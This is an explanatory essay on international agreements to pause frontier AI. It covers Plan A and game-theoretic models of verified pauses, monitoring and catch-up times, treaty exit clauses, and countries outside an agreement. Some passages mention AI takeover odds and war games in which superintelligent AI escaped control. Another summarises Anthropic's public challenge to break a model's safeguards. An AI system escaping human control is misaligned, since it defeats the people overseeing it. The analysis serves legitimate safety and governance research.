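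Forethought worries most that no government would choose to destroy a rival's chips after a breach. Fear of retaliation makes nuclear deterrence work, but here it would discourage the punishment, because a government that destroyed its rival's chips would expect to lose its own. It would also have to destroy the rival's robots and chip factories, which by then would make up most of the physical economy, because they could quickly replace the chips. Forethought suggests letting reliable AI systems bomb data centres automatically when they detect a breach. That would make the threat more credible, but few governments would accept it, and a false alarm could be ruinous.

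Kokotajlo agrees that a government might be too afraid of the consequences to act. He argues that this would happen only if the danger seemed fairly low, perhaps because safety research had gone well, and that the world would still have gained several years. This assumes that governments judge the danger correctly, but he also says his greatest worry is that regulators will approve something dangerous by mistake. Having only 14 hours to decide would make that mistake more likely.

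Forethought would reverse the plan by freezing the number of chips and letting algorithms improve slowly. A country that broke such a deal would need years to build more data centres. Kokotajlo calls this a very reasonable alternative but prefers his own plan. He argues that nobody can uninvent an algorithm, and that new kinds of AI are more likely than larger copies of the old kind to make existing safety methods fail. A hidden project would also be stronger relative to the rest of the world under a freeze than under Plan A. Half a million secret chips would remain 1/400 of the world's total under a freeze, but would be 1/120,000 by 2034 under Plan A.

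More chips make a hidden project less dangerous but a collapse of the deal more dangerous. *Five Counterintuitive Insights from Plan A* gives a 50% chance that the deal would break down or seriously degrade within ten years, and about a 20% chance that a hidden project would overtake the others or force them to race. By those estimates collapse is the larger problem, which favours a freeze, at least at first. Forethought adds that governments could easily allow more chips later but would be very reluctant to destroy chips they already had.

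### How likely the authors think it is

In July 2026 the authors gave a 5–20% chance that Plan A or something like it would happen. The version that Hamamoto read in October gives 3–15%. It also compares the main alternatives, using estimates by one of the authors, Eli Lifland, who says he is "very much not confident" in the exact figures:

| What the United States does | Time from automated programming to AI that could take over | Chance of avoiding an AI takeover | Authors' odds that it happens |
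|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A: agrees a verified slowdown with China | about 6 years | 72% | 3–15% |
| Plan B: sabotages China's AI and uses the lead for safety | 2–3 years | 50% | 8–15% |
| Plan C+: slows its own companies by law | about 1.5 years | 45% | 8–25% |
| Plan C: lets the leading company use some of its lead for safety | about 1.1 years | 40% | 10–20% |
| Plan D: races | about 1 year | 25% | 25–50% |

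The authors also consider an indefinite halt like MIRI's, which they call Plan S. They think it might be better than Plan A, and it would be simpler for inexpert regulators to run. They prefer Plan A because they expect any deal to break down eventually, and a halt would have produced less safety research by then. Plan A could also break down before its timetable is complete. If the risk of breakdown is 50% over ten years and spread evenly, a deal signed in 2029 has slightly less than an even chance of surviving until the restart in 2040.

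Kokotajlo thinks governments could change their minds quickly once AI began to alarm them. His group has run about a hundred war games. In many of them, though not most, the United States and China agreed to shut down AI together, usually after a superintelligent system had escaped control.

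## Gan's model of a pause between two countries

If two countries pause AI development but keep buying chips, either could cheat faster in the second year than in the first. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, built a mathematical model of this problem in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026). Gan used it to study when two rivals would both accept a pause with inspections, and how long both would keep it. In the main example, the countries plan to pause for 36 months but have good reason to do so for only about 19.

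The example begins when AI can do all the programming for AI research. At full speed, the leader would need another 18 months to build AI that beats top experts at almost everything, and the chance of a catastrophe during that time would be 75%. Gan took these figures from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which offers them only as an illustration.

In Gan's simulations, the risk is 80% if both countries race. If the leader alone pauses for 12 months and spends the time on safety research, the risk falls to 29%. If both pause for 12 months, it falls to 27%. The leader can't pause alone for longer than that without letting the follower overtake, but a joint pause can last longer. A joint pause of 24 months reduces the risk to 7%, and one of 36 months reduces it to 2.3%. These results assume that the first country to finish somehow ends the danger from the other's AI.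 If it doesn't, the risk after a joint 24-month pause is still 79%.

### How long a halted leader stays ahead

The follower advances through its own research, at a speed *a*, and through diffusion from the leader. Gan assumes that diffusion closes a fixed share, δ, of the remaining gap, *G*, each month, so diffusion slows as the gap narrows. If the leader halts, the gap shrinks at a monthly rate of *a* + δ*G*.

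The sum *G* + *a*/δ then decays exponentially at the rate δ. It starts at *G*₀ + *a*/δ, where *G*₀ is the gap when the leader halts, and it has fallen to *a*/δ when the gap reaches zero. The time this takes is the catch-up time:

*T* = ln(1 + *u*) / δ

Here *u* = δ*G*₀/*a*, the ratio of diffusion to own research when the leader halts.

If the follower is six months behind and gets about 80% of its progress from diffusion, then *u* is about 3.9 and δ is about 0.132, so the catch-up time is ln(4.9)/0.132, or 12 months. The follower would need only six months at its initial speed, but it slows down because it relies more and more on its own slow research. It closes 69% of the gap in the first six months and needs another six for the rest.

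The formula explains why catching up could take twice as long as the lag, but the 12-month figure came from the AI Futures Project, which had estimated that China was four to eight months behind and would need about a year to catch a halted United States. Gan worked backwards from that estimate and calculated that diffusion would have to account for 94% of the follower's progress if the lag were four months, 80% if it were six and 58% if it were eight.

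Scher and colleagues expected China to catch up in about six months, which would be right if copying did not slow down. Gan's assumption that it does slow down seems reasonable for methods that spread through papers and hiring. It is less convincing for distillation, because the halted leader's best public model would stay on the market for the follower to copy.

If diffusion supplies 80% of the follower's progress, the catch-up time is always about twice the lag. NDTV reported that the UK's AI Security Institute put the lag of leading Chinese open-weight models at six to ten months for most of 2025 and at four to seven months more recently. By Gan's formula, the catch-up time would have fallen from about 12–20 months to about 8–14 months.

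A leader that slows down without stopping can stay ahead as long as it matches the speed of the follower's own research. In the full version of Gan's model, where research speeds up as AI improves, this takes just under 1% of the leader's computing power, compared with 50% at full speed. But the leader would have almost no time to respond if the follower sped up, and the overall risk would still be 72%, mostly from the follower's AI. Some domestic rules raise the overall risk. A monthly limit on the leader's risk, for example, raises it from 80% to 97%, because the limit slows the leader most when AI is most dangerous, and the follower, which has no such limit, then catches up.

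### The four payoffs

Gan treats the agreement as a game in which each country either pauses or advances. Survival is worth 1 to each country, and control over what follows is worth another 4. If both pause or both race, they can expect equal shares of control. Each payoff is the value of the outcome multiplied by the chance of avoiding a catastrophe, minus the cost:

| What a country gets if | Value if it survives | Chance of catastrophe | Cost | Payoff |
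|---|---|---|---|---|
| It advances and the rival doesn't respond in time | 1 + 4 = 5 | 20% | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 1 + 2 = 3 | 10% | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1 + 2 = 3 | 40% | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It pauses while the rival advances | 1 | 20% | 0.2 | 0.6 |

A country does best if it breaks the agreement and gets away with it, because it then has sole control. A joint pause is second best, since each country keeps half the control at low risk. A race offers the same half at much greater risk and expense. The worst outcome is keeping the agreement while the rival breaks it and takes sole control.

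Without inspections, the two countries face a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever its rival does, each country does better by advancing. Its payoff is 3.2 instead of 2.5 if the rival pauses, and 1.0 instead of 0.6 if the rival advances. Both therefore advance and get 1.0, though each would get 2.5 if both paused.

All these payoffs are assumptions. Gan admits that there is no evidence to guide the values assigned to survival and control, and also chose the catastrophe percentages for the example. The payoffs show how the parts of an agreement depend on each other, but a government can't use them to estimate how long a real agreement would last.

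### How much monitoring an agreement needs

Let *m* be the average number of times a month that inspectors would discover a secret programme if one existed. They have to discover it within the response window, *w*. If the follower is cheating, *w* is its catch-up time minus any delay before the leader can restart. The chance that cheating goes undiscovered for the whole window is *e*⁻ᵐʷ.

A country that inspectors catch in time gets 1.0, because its rival restarts and both race. The threat to restart is believable because racing pays the rival 1.0 and waiting only 0.6. A country that escapes gets 3.2. Keeping the agreement pays 2.5, so cheating isn't worthwhile if

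3.2 × *e*⁻ᵐʷ + 1.0 × (1 − *e*⁻ᵐʷ) ≤ 2.5

This simplifies to *e*⁻ᵐʷ ≤ 1.5/2.2, or about 0.68. Taking logarithms gives the least monitoring that deters cheating:

*m* ≥ 0.383 / *w*

The countries also have to be willing to pay for the monitoring. Gan sets its cost to each of them at 27*m*. A joint pause is worth 1.5 more than a race, so neither will accept monitoring that costs more than 1.5:

*m* ≤ 1.5 / 27 ≈ 0.0556

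Both conditions can hold only if 0.383/*w* is no more than 0.0556 discoveries per month, an average of one every 18 months. The response window *w* must therefore be at least 6.89 months. Gan calls this minimum the critical window.

At the start of the pause the window is 12 months, so an *m* of 0.032 is enough to deter cheating. But the deterrence is weak, because a country that cheated would have a 68% chance of succeeding. The 32% chance of getting caught is enough only because getting caught would lower the country's payoff by 1.5 compared with keeping the agreement, while success would raise it by 0.7.

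Few defence ministries would accept those odds. To reduce a cheat's chance of success to 10% at the start of the pause, *m* would have to be 0.19, more than three times what either country would pay for. At the highest level they would pay for, a cheat would still have a 51% chance. The assumed cost also covers only resources and leaves out the military secrets that inspectors might learn, which Coe and Vaynman consider the main reason that arms control is rare.

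### Why the agreement runs out of time

Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, even during a pause, and that quadrupling the computing power for research doubles its speed. A follower that cheats later therefore starts with the same AI but more chips, and it catches up sooner. The leader has less time to respond, so inspections have to find violations faster, which costs more:

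| Months since the pause began | Response window (months) | Least monitoring that deters (*m*) | Payoff from pausing, after paying for monitoring | Better than racing (1.0)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 | No |

The window falls below the critical 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, inspectors could still deter cheating, but both countries would rather race than pay for the inspections. The gap between their best models is the same as on the first day, so a government that watched only the gap would miss the problem.

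The assumed growth in computing power is fast but not unreasonable. It matches Epoch AI's estimate that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. The world's total grew somewhat more slowly, tripling in 2025, and in October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the capacity added each quarter was doubling every nine months. Companies under a pause might also buy fewer chips. Slower growth would make the agreement last longer, and if the parties froze the number of chips, as Forethought suggested for Plan A, the window would stop shrinking. Plan A itself combines a five-year pause with growing computing power, and Gan's result is a reason to avoid that combination.

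More fundamentally, a successful breakout may matter less than Gan assumes. In the game, the leader loses once the follower passes the leader's frozen frontier. But in Gan's simulation, the leader still reaches expert-level AI first, in month 39.6, even if the follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits the full 36 months. The follower's research slows down after it passes the leader because it has nobody left to learn from. As Gan acknowledges, a breakout is decisive in this model only if the follower can do something important with a temporary lead, such as launch a crippling cyberattack. If all that mattered was who finished first, the follower would have little reason to cheat.

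### What would make it last longer

Gan reruns the model with different assumptions, and the date moves a great deal:

| Change | Agreement holds until month |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | never starts |
| The leader needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
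| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader but is still six months behind | never starts |
| The two are equal, and a six-month lead would be decisive | never starts |
| The two are equal, and a 12-month lead would be decisive | 12.4 |

Cheaper monitoring helps most. At half the cost, the agreement lasts almost as long as it needs to, which is until month 31.8. After that, the pause would end before a cheat could catch up. Each month of delay in restarting shortens the response window by a month. A government could reduce this delay without its rival's help by keeping its research teams together and data centres ready.

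With matched safety research, the two countries would agree to do equal amounts of it, and inspectors would check that they did. Gan estimates that this would cut the risk of catastrophe during a 36-month pause by about a third. In the game, the lower risk makes pausing more attractive, so cheating is less tempting and both countries will pay more for monitoring. The critical window falls to 5.44 months. This seems the most practical of the changes, since both countries would want the research anyway and the inspectors monitoring the pause might be able to check it too.

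An agreement between near-equals is harder to keep. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would not depend on diffusion, so its progress would not slow as it caught up. It would need 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. But if monitoring cost half as much as assumed, even these two countries could start an agreement. If they were equal in capability too, any secret advance would immediately put the cheating country ahead, and the outcome would depend on how long a lead it needed to win.

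China may be closer to that position than the follower in the main example, whose own research runs only as fast as 1.7% of the leader's computing power would allow. The estimate that American companies have 16 times as much usable computing power as Chinese ones puts China at about 6% of the American level. China's own research would then run at about a quarter of American speed under Gan's square-root rule. Gan reports a case close to this, at 27%, in which the agreement holds only until month 8.

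### When self-interest favours a moratorium

Six months before Gan's paper, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (May 2026) asked a simpler question in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, which was whether a country could prefer to pause for purely selfish reasons. Their model has no inspectors and no passage of time. Two countries each choose once between racing to superintelligence and pausing to make it as safe as possible. A country that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control of what it built, while a country that pauses and wins has no such risk. The 15% is a rough figure based on surveys of AI researchers.

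Four variables determine the choice. The capability gap sets each country's chance of winning. The winner's advantage, *W*, runs from 0, if second place is as good as first, to 1, if the winner takes everything. The harm from uncontrolled superintelligence, *C*, falls on both countries and is measured on a scale where the benefit of winning safely is 1. Technological uncertainty, σ, is how far luck can outweigh a lead.

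A country that expects its rival to pause should pause too if

*C* ≥ *W*/(1 − *s*) × (1 − *e*⁻ᴮ) × *q* − 1

If it expects its rival to race, it should still pause if

*C* ≥ *sW*/(1 − *s*) × (*e*ᴮ − 1) × *q* − 1

Here *s* is the chance that a racing winner keeps control (0.85), *q* is the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice, and *B* = (1 − *s*)/σ is the head start that a country gains by cutting corners. With *W* = 1 and σ = 0.1, which is the most hostile case that Roussel and colleagues plot, the formulas give these thresholds:

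| | Pauses if the rival pauses | Pauses even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Either country in an even race | *C* above 1.6 | *C* above 8.9 |
| Leader with an 80% chance of winning | *C* above 0.04 | *C* above 2.9 |
| Follower with a 20% chance of winning | *C* above 3.1 | *C* above 14.8 |

When neither country is ahead, both race if they think losing control would be less than 1.6 times as bad as winning would be good. Roussel and colleagues call this situation Preemption. If both countries think losing control would be more than 8.9 times as bad, each pauses whatever the other does, which is called Safe Harmony. Between these two thresholds, a joint pause and a race are both stable, and each country's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. This situation is called Trust. A fourth situation, Subversion, can arise when one country is well ahead. The leader pauses out of caution,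 and the follower races to overtake it.

A smaller prize lowers the thresholds. If the loser keeps 30% of the benefit, the threshold for an even race falls from 1.6 to 0.8. More uncertainty about who would win also lowers the thresholds, because cutting corners then improves a country's chances less.

In *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) of RAND reached a similar result with a simpler rule. Let *A* be the payoff for finishing first, *B* the payoff for finishing second, *c* the shared loss if either country develops AI recklessly, and *x* a careful country's chance of beating a reckless one. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) is greater than *c*. If *c* is greater, careful development by both is also stable. For example, if a careful country would beat a reckless one 30% of the time, the shared loss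 has to exceed only a fifth of the difference between the two payoffs.

Another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), starts from a game in which each country's best policy is to sabotage the other. Cooperation becomes possible only after Root adds accumulating risks, such as misuse and loss of control, to the model.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are moving towards a moratorium because the perceived harm from losing control of AI has been rising. They cite the open letters of 2023, opinion polls, President Biden's executive order and the founding of national AI safety institutes. This is evidence that researchers and voters are worried, but weak evidence about the governments that would have to sign a moratorium. Most of it dates from 2023 and 2024, and Biden's order is no longer in force. Two of the seven authors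 work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, but this doesn't affect the algebra.

### What a leader would have to believe

In both Gan's model and that of Roussel and colleagues, countries are more willing to pause if they think racing is more dangerous and winning is worth less. Both models also show that two countries that would gain from a joint pause can still end up racing, because racing is the best reply to a rival that races. Abraham and colleagues conclude that verification matters even when both countries want the same thing, since each has to know that the other is holding back.

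The models differ on whether an agreement is easier when the two countries are nearly equal. In Roussel and colleagues' formulas, a larger lead lowers the leader's threshold but raises the follower's, and an agreement needs both countries. A joint pause is stable at a *C* of 1.6 between equals, but only at 3.1 if the leader has an 80% chance of winning. Their statement that the temptation to race peaks when two countries are nearly equal is therefore true only of the leader. In Gan's model, equality makes an agreement harder because it shortens the response window. Together, the results suggest that equals would be more willing to sign an agreement but less able to enforce it.

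Placing more value on survival does not always help a pause hold, either. Gan sets the value of control at 4 and survival at 1. With the other numbers unchanged, if survival were worth more than 8, a government would do better by pausing than by cheating, even without inspectors. If it were worth between 3 and 8, a government would still gain by cheating, and a rival that discovered this would prefer waiting to restarting such a dangerous race. The rival's threat to restart would then not be credible, so no amount of monitoring could deter a breakout.

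Gan finds the same effect after replacing the game's mild risks with those from the simulation, where a race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe. At first neither country would dare to restart. The threat to do so becomes believable after 6.1 months of safety research, and the agreement then holds only until month 10.4. If a race carries a 28% risk instead, the threat is believable from the start, but pausing is worth so little that the agreement collapses almost immediately.

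A leader would also have to believe that pausing costs less than racing. Of the 1.5 that each country gains from a joint pause, 0.6 is money saved on development. Many officials would instead expect a pause to be expensive, since it would hurt companies and investors. If pausing cost as much as racing, the gain would be only 0.9 and the critical window would rise to about 27 months. The window is always far shorter than that, so no agreement could start.

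Above all, the leader would have to expect to keep its position, as both models assume it does. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a leader that pauses together with its rival is as likely to reach superintelligence first as it was before, so it needs little persuading. In Gan's model, each country's share of control is likewise the same after a pause as after a race. MIRI's draft and Plan A would instead move the United States towards parity with China.

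Suppose that the leader expects 80% of the control after a race but only half under an agreement. Under Gan's formulas, pausing is still better for the leader than racing, by 0.78, but cheating is better than either. Monitoring could not deter the leader from cheating, because the follower, which expects only 20% of the control after a race, would rather wait than restart one. Letting the leader keep a larger share under the agreement can make the follower more tempted to cheat. If the leader would get 60% of the control either way, the follower gains less from pausing, and Gan finds that the agreement holds only until month 2.9.

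## A third country outside the agreement

Both of these models include only the two rivals. A country that had not signed could still build what the rivals had agreed not to build, and Finke considers how the signatories should prepare for that. In Finke's example, China and the members of NATO have signed a cap on training compute. The cap would bind France, and therefore Mistral, but not Japan, India, Israel or the Gulf states unless they joined.

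Finke thinks every country able to host frontier AI would probably sign eventually, because governments that believed AI endangered everyone would pressure the rest. The case of a country determined not to sign is a deliberately pessimistic test.

### Four months' notice

In the scenario, a non-signatory that used to be far behind acquires enough chips for a training run at the agreed limit and starts building a data centre for them. Once it finishes, it will be roughly level with the leading signatories. Those signatories need to be able to leave the agreement soon enough to stay ahead.

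Finke therefore bases the notice period on construction times. The assumed limit is about what one American data centre contributes to a current frontier training run. The fastest plan for building a gigawatt-scale site allows 12 months, and the fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre is about four months. Finke recommends four months' notice, so a signatory that gave notice on the day an outsider began construction could start training no later than the outsider. Four months is fairly short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in a survey Finke cites.

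The reasoning is sound for a high cap, but only if the outsider has to build a data centre. The host of an existing one could take it over, and Southeast Asia already has more capacity than customers. Under a low cap, construction is hardly an obstacle, because a four-month run at MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 250 H100s, which would fit in three shipping containers. Finke acknowledges that four months could be too long if the smallest restricted data centre became easier to build.

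A leading country could not stay ahead of an outsider by withdrawing from MIRI's draft agreement (Scher et al.), because it would have to give a year's notice and surrender its large clusters. The agreement therefore has to rely on stopping the outsider.

### What earlier treaties say about exit

Finke examined the exit rules of eight earlier agreements and found that none specifies when the whole treaty should end because it has achieved its purpose. They mostly set out how one country may leave early. START required six months' notice, and the Biological Weapons Convention requires three. The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons requires twelve, and a departing country that is at war stays bound until its war ends. A notice period can also leave time for bargaining. North Korea announced in 1993 that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty and changed its mind before the period ran out,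 though it left ten years later.

The closest precedent for Finke's scenario is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their defences against each other's missiles. The United States withdrew in 2002, without its treaty partner's agreement, because of threats from third parties. President George W. Bush said that the treaty hindered protection against "future terrorist or rogue-state missile attacks". If an AI agreement allowed withdrawal on similar grounds, a leading country that wanted to race its main rival could cite an outsider's new data centre as its reason for leaving.

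A signatory could sometimes leave even if the treaty had no exit clause. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sometimes allows withdrawal after a fundamental change of circumstances, and Finke thinks a non-signatory with a realistic chance of overtaking the signatories would be a likely example. But this ground covers only changes that the parties did not foresee, so governments that had discussed third entrants during the negotiations would struggle to use it.

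An exit clause matters when the two leaders disagree about how close an outsider is to catching up. If both were worried about the same outsider, they could agree to raise the cap at once and would not need the clause. Finke would leave the clause out if no non-signatory could develop frontier AI.

### Conditions for raising the cap

Finke's main subject is the relaxation condition. Finke thinks a good one would track the real danger, leave no doubt about whether the parties had met it, respect their sovereignty and have worked before. Finke considers tracking the danger the most important of these and precedent the least.

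No condition does well on all four criteria. A fixed end date is easy to check, but it doesn't depend on whether AI has become safer, and companies could spend the last months preparing to race. A period without AI accidents is weak evidence that more capable systems would be safe, and anyone who wanted to keep the cap could cause an accident. If the condition were a joint international project, a country whose participation was essential could delay everyone else by refusing to join.

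Raising the cap as safety research progresses would track the danger best, but that progress is hard to test. Finke describes an experiment in which Sharma and colleagues (2025), at Anthropic, invited people to break an AI system's safeguards. After 3,000 hours, nobody had got harmful answers to all ten test questions. When the developers opened a later version of the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. A treaty that relied on the first result would have raised the cap too soon.

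Finke proposes postponing the choice. The agreement would run for five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions covering AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and damage to society. If the parties could not agree on the conditions within the five years, they could extend the cap for two years or let it end. This copies the ozone treaties, in which governments first committed to research and agreed on binding limits two years later. The AI limits, however, would apply from the start.

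This is a sensible way to handle a question that nobody can answer yet. But every condition on the list concerns whether AI is safe, and a third country close to catching up would put pressure on the leading states to raise the cap whether or not AI was safe. How serious this problem is depends largely on whether a third country could catch up within the five years.

### How long an outsider would take

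The following example, which is only an illustration, applies Gan's formula for catch-up time to a country that Gan does not model. This country stays two years behind both leaders until they stop.

If the outsider copies nothing, it covers the gap at its usual speed and arrives in 24 months. Suppose instead that diffusion supplies about 58% of its progress at first. The ratio of diffusion to own research, *u*, is then 1.4, and diffusion closes a share δ = 0.583/24 ≈ 0.0243 of the remaining gap each month. The catch-up time is

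*T* = ln(1 + 1.4) / 0.0243 ≈ 36 months

The outsider closes about three-quarters of the gap in the first 24 months and needs another 12 to close the rest. An outsider that copies more catches up later because it has less research of its own to rely on once there is little left to copy. Both versions of the outsider were moving at the same speed when the leaders stopped, so copying more gave it no head start.

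These figures assume that the outsider's computing power stays constant. If it doubles every six months, as Gan assumes for the follower, research speed doubles every year and the outsider arrives much sooner:

| Initial progress from diffusion | Arrival with constant computing power | Arrival with growing computing power |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24 months | 15 months |
| 58% | 36 months | 21 months |
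| 80% | 48 months | 27 months |

In every case, the outsider catches up before Finke's five years are over. Even with constant computing power, the outsider would take that long only if diffusion supplied almost 90% of its progress. The "couple of years" that Scher and colleagues allow for the next country to catch up is in the middle of the range.

Open-weight models could shorten these times further. The best ones trail the closed frontier by about four months, so the outsider could download one on the first day and begin with a sixth of the original gap. With constant computing power, it would then need four months to catch up if none of its progress came from diffusion, or about nine if 58% did. This probably exaggerates the danger, because a country that can run a downloaded model can't necessarily build a better one. Still, leaders who planned a long pause would have good reason to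 stop their companies from publishing weights, starting well before the pause.

In the 58% case, restricting chip exports delays the outsider about as much as secrecy does. Under Gan's rule that research speed rises with the square root of computing power, halving the outsider's chips would slow its own research by 29%, and it would arrive in 45 months instead of 36. Halving diffusion through secrecy would delay its arrival to about 44 months. Secrecy does more in Gan's main example, where the follower relies more on copying. Halving diffusion there adds 2.9 months to a catch-up time of 12, while cutting the follower's research speed by a quarter adds 1.5.

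The leaders could also resume slow progress. In Gan's constant-speed model, an outsider never overtakes leaders who advance at least as fast as its own research does. In the 58% case, that is about 42% of the leaders' former pace. A treaty could provide for this with something like the escalator clause of 1930, which let the naval powers exceed their limits if a country outside the treaty built too much. Unlike withdrawal, this would keep the leaders bound to each other. But the naval clause removed the fixed limit it was supposed to protect, and 42% of full speed is a lot to concede to one outsider.

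### Denying chips to outsiders

MIRI's draft is designed to keep outsiders from getting that far. Only members could own AI chips or the factories that make them, and requests to sell either to a non-member would normally be refused. Supplying non-members with even ordinary chips made with 28-nanometre or more advanced technology would require the technical body's permission. A country that refused to sign would therefore risk losing its supply of chips for phones and computers as well as for AI.

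Non-members could still rent chips in members' data centres, where inspectors would watch for forbidden training. Scher and colleagues suggest the members could also stop renting to non-members, or cut them off from AI models altogether. If a country went ahead with forbidden training anyway, the members could impose sanctions, freeze assets, refuse visas and appeal to the UN Security Council before considering force.

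However, Ansari points out that export controls don't by themselves show what a buyer does with chips or whether the buyer has passed them on through another country. They also can't stop a restricted buyer from renting equivalent chips or combining weaker ones. Denying chips to an outsider is much more promising when the agreement sets a high cap. A four-month run at 10²⁷ FLOP would take 250,000 H100s, which would be hard to collect in secret, but one at MIRI's limit would take only 250.

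Force is even less reliable, because a country that never signed MIRI's agreement would not have promised to tolerate a strike on its data centres. India and Israel, which are outside the agreement in Finke's scenario, also have nuclear weapons.

Denying a country chips also gives it a reason to make its own, as American controls have done in China. Developing that ability takes many years, so it matters little for a short pause but could matter a great deal over the decades that MIRI has in mind.

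### Paying countries to join

The leaders could instead offer outsiders a share of AI's benefits. Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" (2024), named after President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme, proposes that the United States and its allies regulate their own frontier AI, share its benefits with other countries, and keep chips from countries that might undermine the arrangement. The bargain resembles the one in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but offers access to AI rather than nuclear power.

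Plan A offers other countries more. It would give money and influence to those that host data centres, make research open to everyone, and raise the rest of the world's share of computing power from about 12% to 45% by 2040.

How much an outsider would value such an offer depends on what it wants. A government that wants better hospitals or a share of the profits might well accept, because access to the leaders' models would be cheaper than building its own. A government that fears dependence on foreign AI would gain little, since the leaders could cut off its access at any time. Data centres on its own territory would reassure it more, but would also bring it closer to a breakout. Plan A responds that the leaders could disable or destroy the chips, but a government worried about dependence would object to that.

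*AI breakout time*, an essay rushed out before the Trump–Xi summit of September 2026, mentions another possible inducement. The leading countries could let others catch up to the frozen frontier but go no further. This would avoid the permanent inequality that India complained about in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and a country that only wanted parity would have no reason to stay out. But inspectors would have to watch more countries at the limit, and Gan's results suggest that agreements among equals leave less time to respond to cheating.

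### A seat at the table

A country might also join in return for a say in the rules, but MIRI's draft gives most members very little. They could recommend amendments and attend a review conference every three years, while the United States and China alone would decide. Those two could admit others to the council. Scher and colleagues expect the permanent members of the UN Security Council and other strong states to join only if it serves their interests, and they leave the choice of who gets a seat to the negotiations.

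Each new seat would add a veto, because the council acts only by consensus. That would make the cap harder to raise, which suits MIRI's purpose, but also make inspections easier to block. Finke suggests letting a chosen group of signatories approve a relaxation without the rest. This would avoid deadlock, but the excluded countries might question what they had gained by joining.

Some places could take part without joining the agreement. Taiwan does not belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it accepts nuclear inspections under an arrangement with the United States and the IAEA. Scher and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for its chip factories. Taiwan depends heavily on American support, so its example is a poor guide to how France or India would react. In 1922, for example, France accepted a low ceiling on battleships but was so offended that it refused limits on smaller ships.

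### Reassurance by the leader

A third country might race because it fears what the leading states would later do to it. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, study how the United States could reduce such fears by showing that it would not use powerful AI to threaten another country's survival. They want to prevent an adversary from starting a war to stop the United States from developing such AI, but similar assurances could also give a third country less reason to build its own.

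They describe two ways to make the promise believable. The first is to make breaking it damaging to the side that made it, for example by making the promise publicly, so that a president who broke it would lose credibility at home and abroad. The second is what they call a foreclosure guarantee, a step that would make such an attack difficult or impossible.

Efforts to reassure other countries face two problems. The rewards of dominance might be so great that an aggressive government would willingly accept the consequences of breaking its word, so it could pretend to be restrained until it was strong enough. Governments also change, and one president's good intentions are weak evidence of the next one's. Patell and Guest accept that full reassurance would be very hard if other countries were sure that the United States was about to become dominant and wanted to use its power against them.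 They think real governments are much less certain, so modest measures might be enough to prevent a war.

A joint halt would reassure outside countries, because leaders without superintelligence can't use it against anyone. Their fear would return when the leaders prepared to raise the cap. Outside countries would then have to trust a promise about systems far more powerful than any they had seen, so the leaders would do well to settle beforehand how they would share control. Reassurance would not stop a country that was racing for profit or wanted to dominate others.

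### What other countries have said

Governments outside the two leading powers have said they are worried about AI and also that they want more of it. In November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States, China, France, India and the United Arab Emirates, signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. At the Paris summit in February 2025, President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of investment in French AI. France, India, China and dozens of other countries, but not the United States or Britain, also signed a statement there that called for wider access to the technology.

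The Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, told the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that middle powers had to act together, because countries that were not at the table would be on the menu. None of these statements shows whether the country concerned would accept a cap set by the United States and China. But they suggest that many governments would ask for access and a voice in return, and that France would not easily give up its ambitions.

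Some people in middle powers see a more modest role for their countries. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, a commentary that does not represent the Australian government's position, accepts that such countries "cannot enforce a pause". It argues that they could draft standards in neutral language, which the two rivals could adopt without seeming to give in to each other. Such standards could help with rules that each rival would want regardless of what the other did, such as protecting its models from theft. A cap on training would be harder, because each rival would accept it only if the other did too.

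### Two countries first, or everyone

The main argument for starting with the United States and China is that two countries can reach an agreement faster than a larger group, because there are fewer conflicting demands to settle. Almost all frontier developers are in those two countries. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* counts about two dozen frontier labs across both, most of them with ties to the state. It argues that rules are possible now but will become harder to agree on as commercial networks spread, much as companies' foreign ties have already made tariffs less effective.

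The staged plan by Scher and colleagues also begins with two countries. The United States and China would exchange reports that serve as templates for other countries, then use their combined influence to bring nearly every other country into the agreement. That influence is considerable, since few governments could afford to lose trade with both.

The case for wider talks is that a cap on two countries does not protect anyone from a third. If only the most cautious countries stop, they lose ground to less cautious ones. Countries that had no part in writing the rules may also refuse to follow them, and they could buy chips during the months the two rivals spend negotiating.

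However, talks among all countries would probably take too long. The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature almost three years after the first American draft of August 1965. In the examples above, an outsider two years behind catches up in 15 to 48 months, so the leaders could lose their advantage before the talks end.

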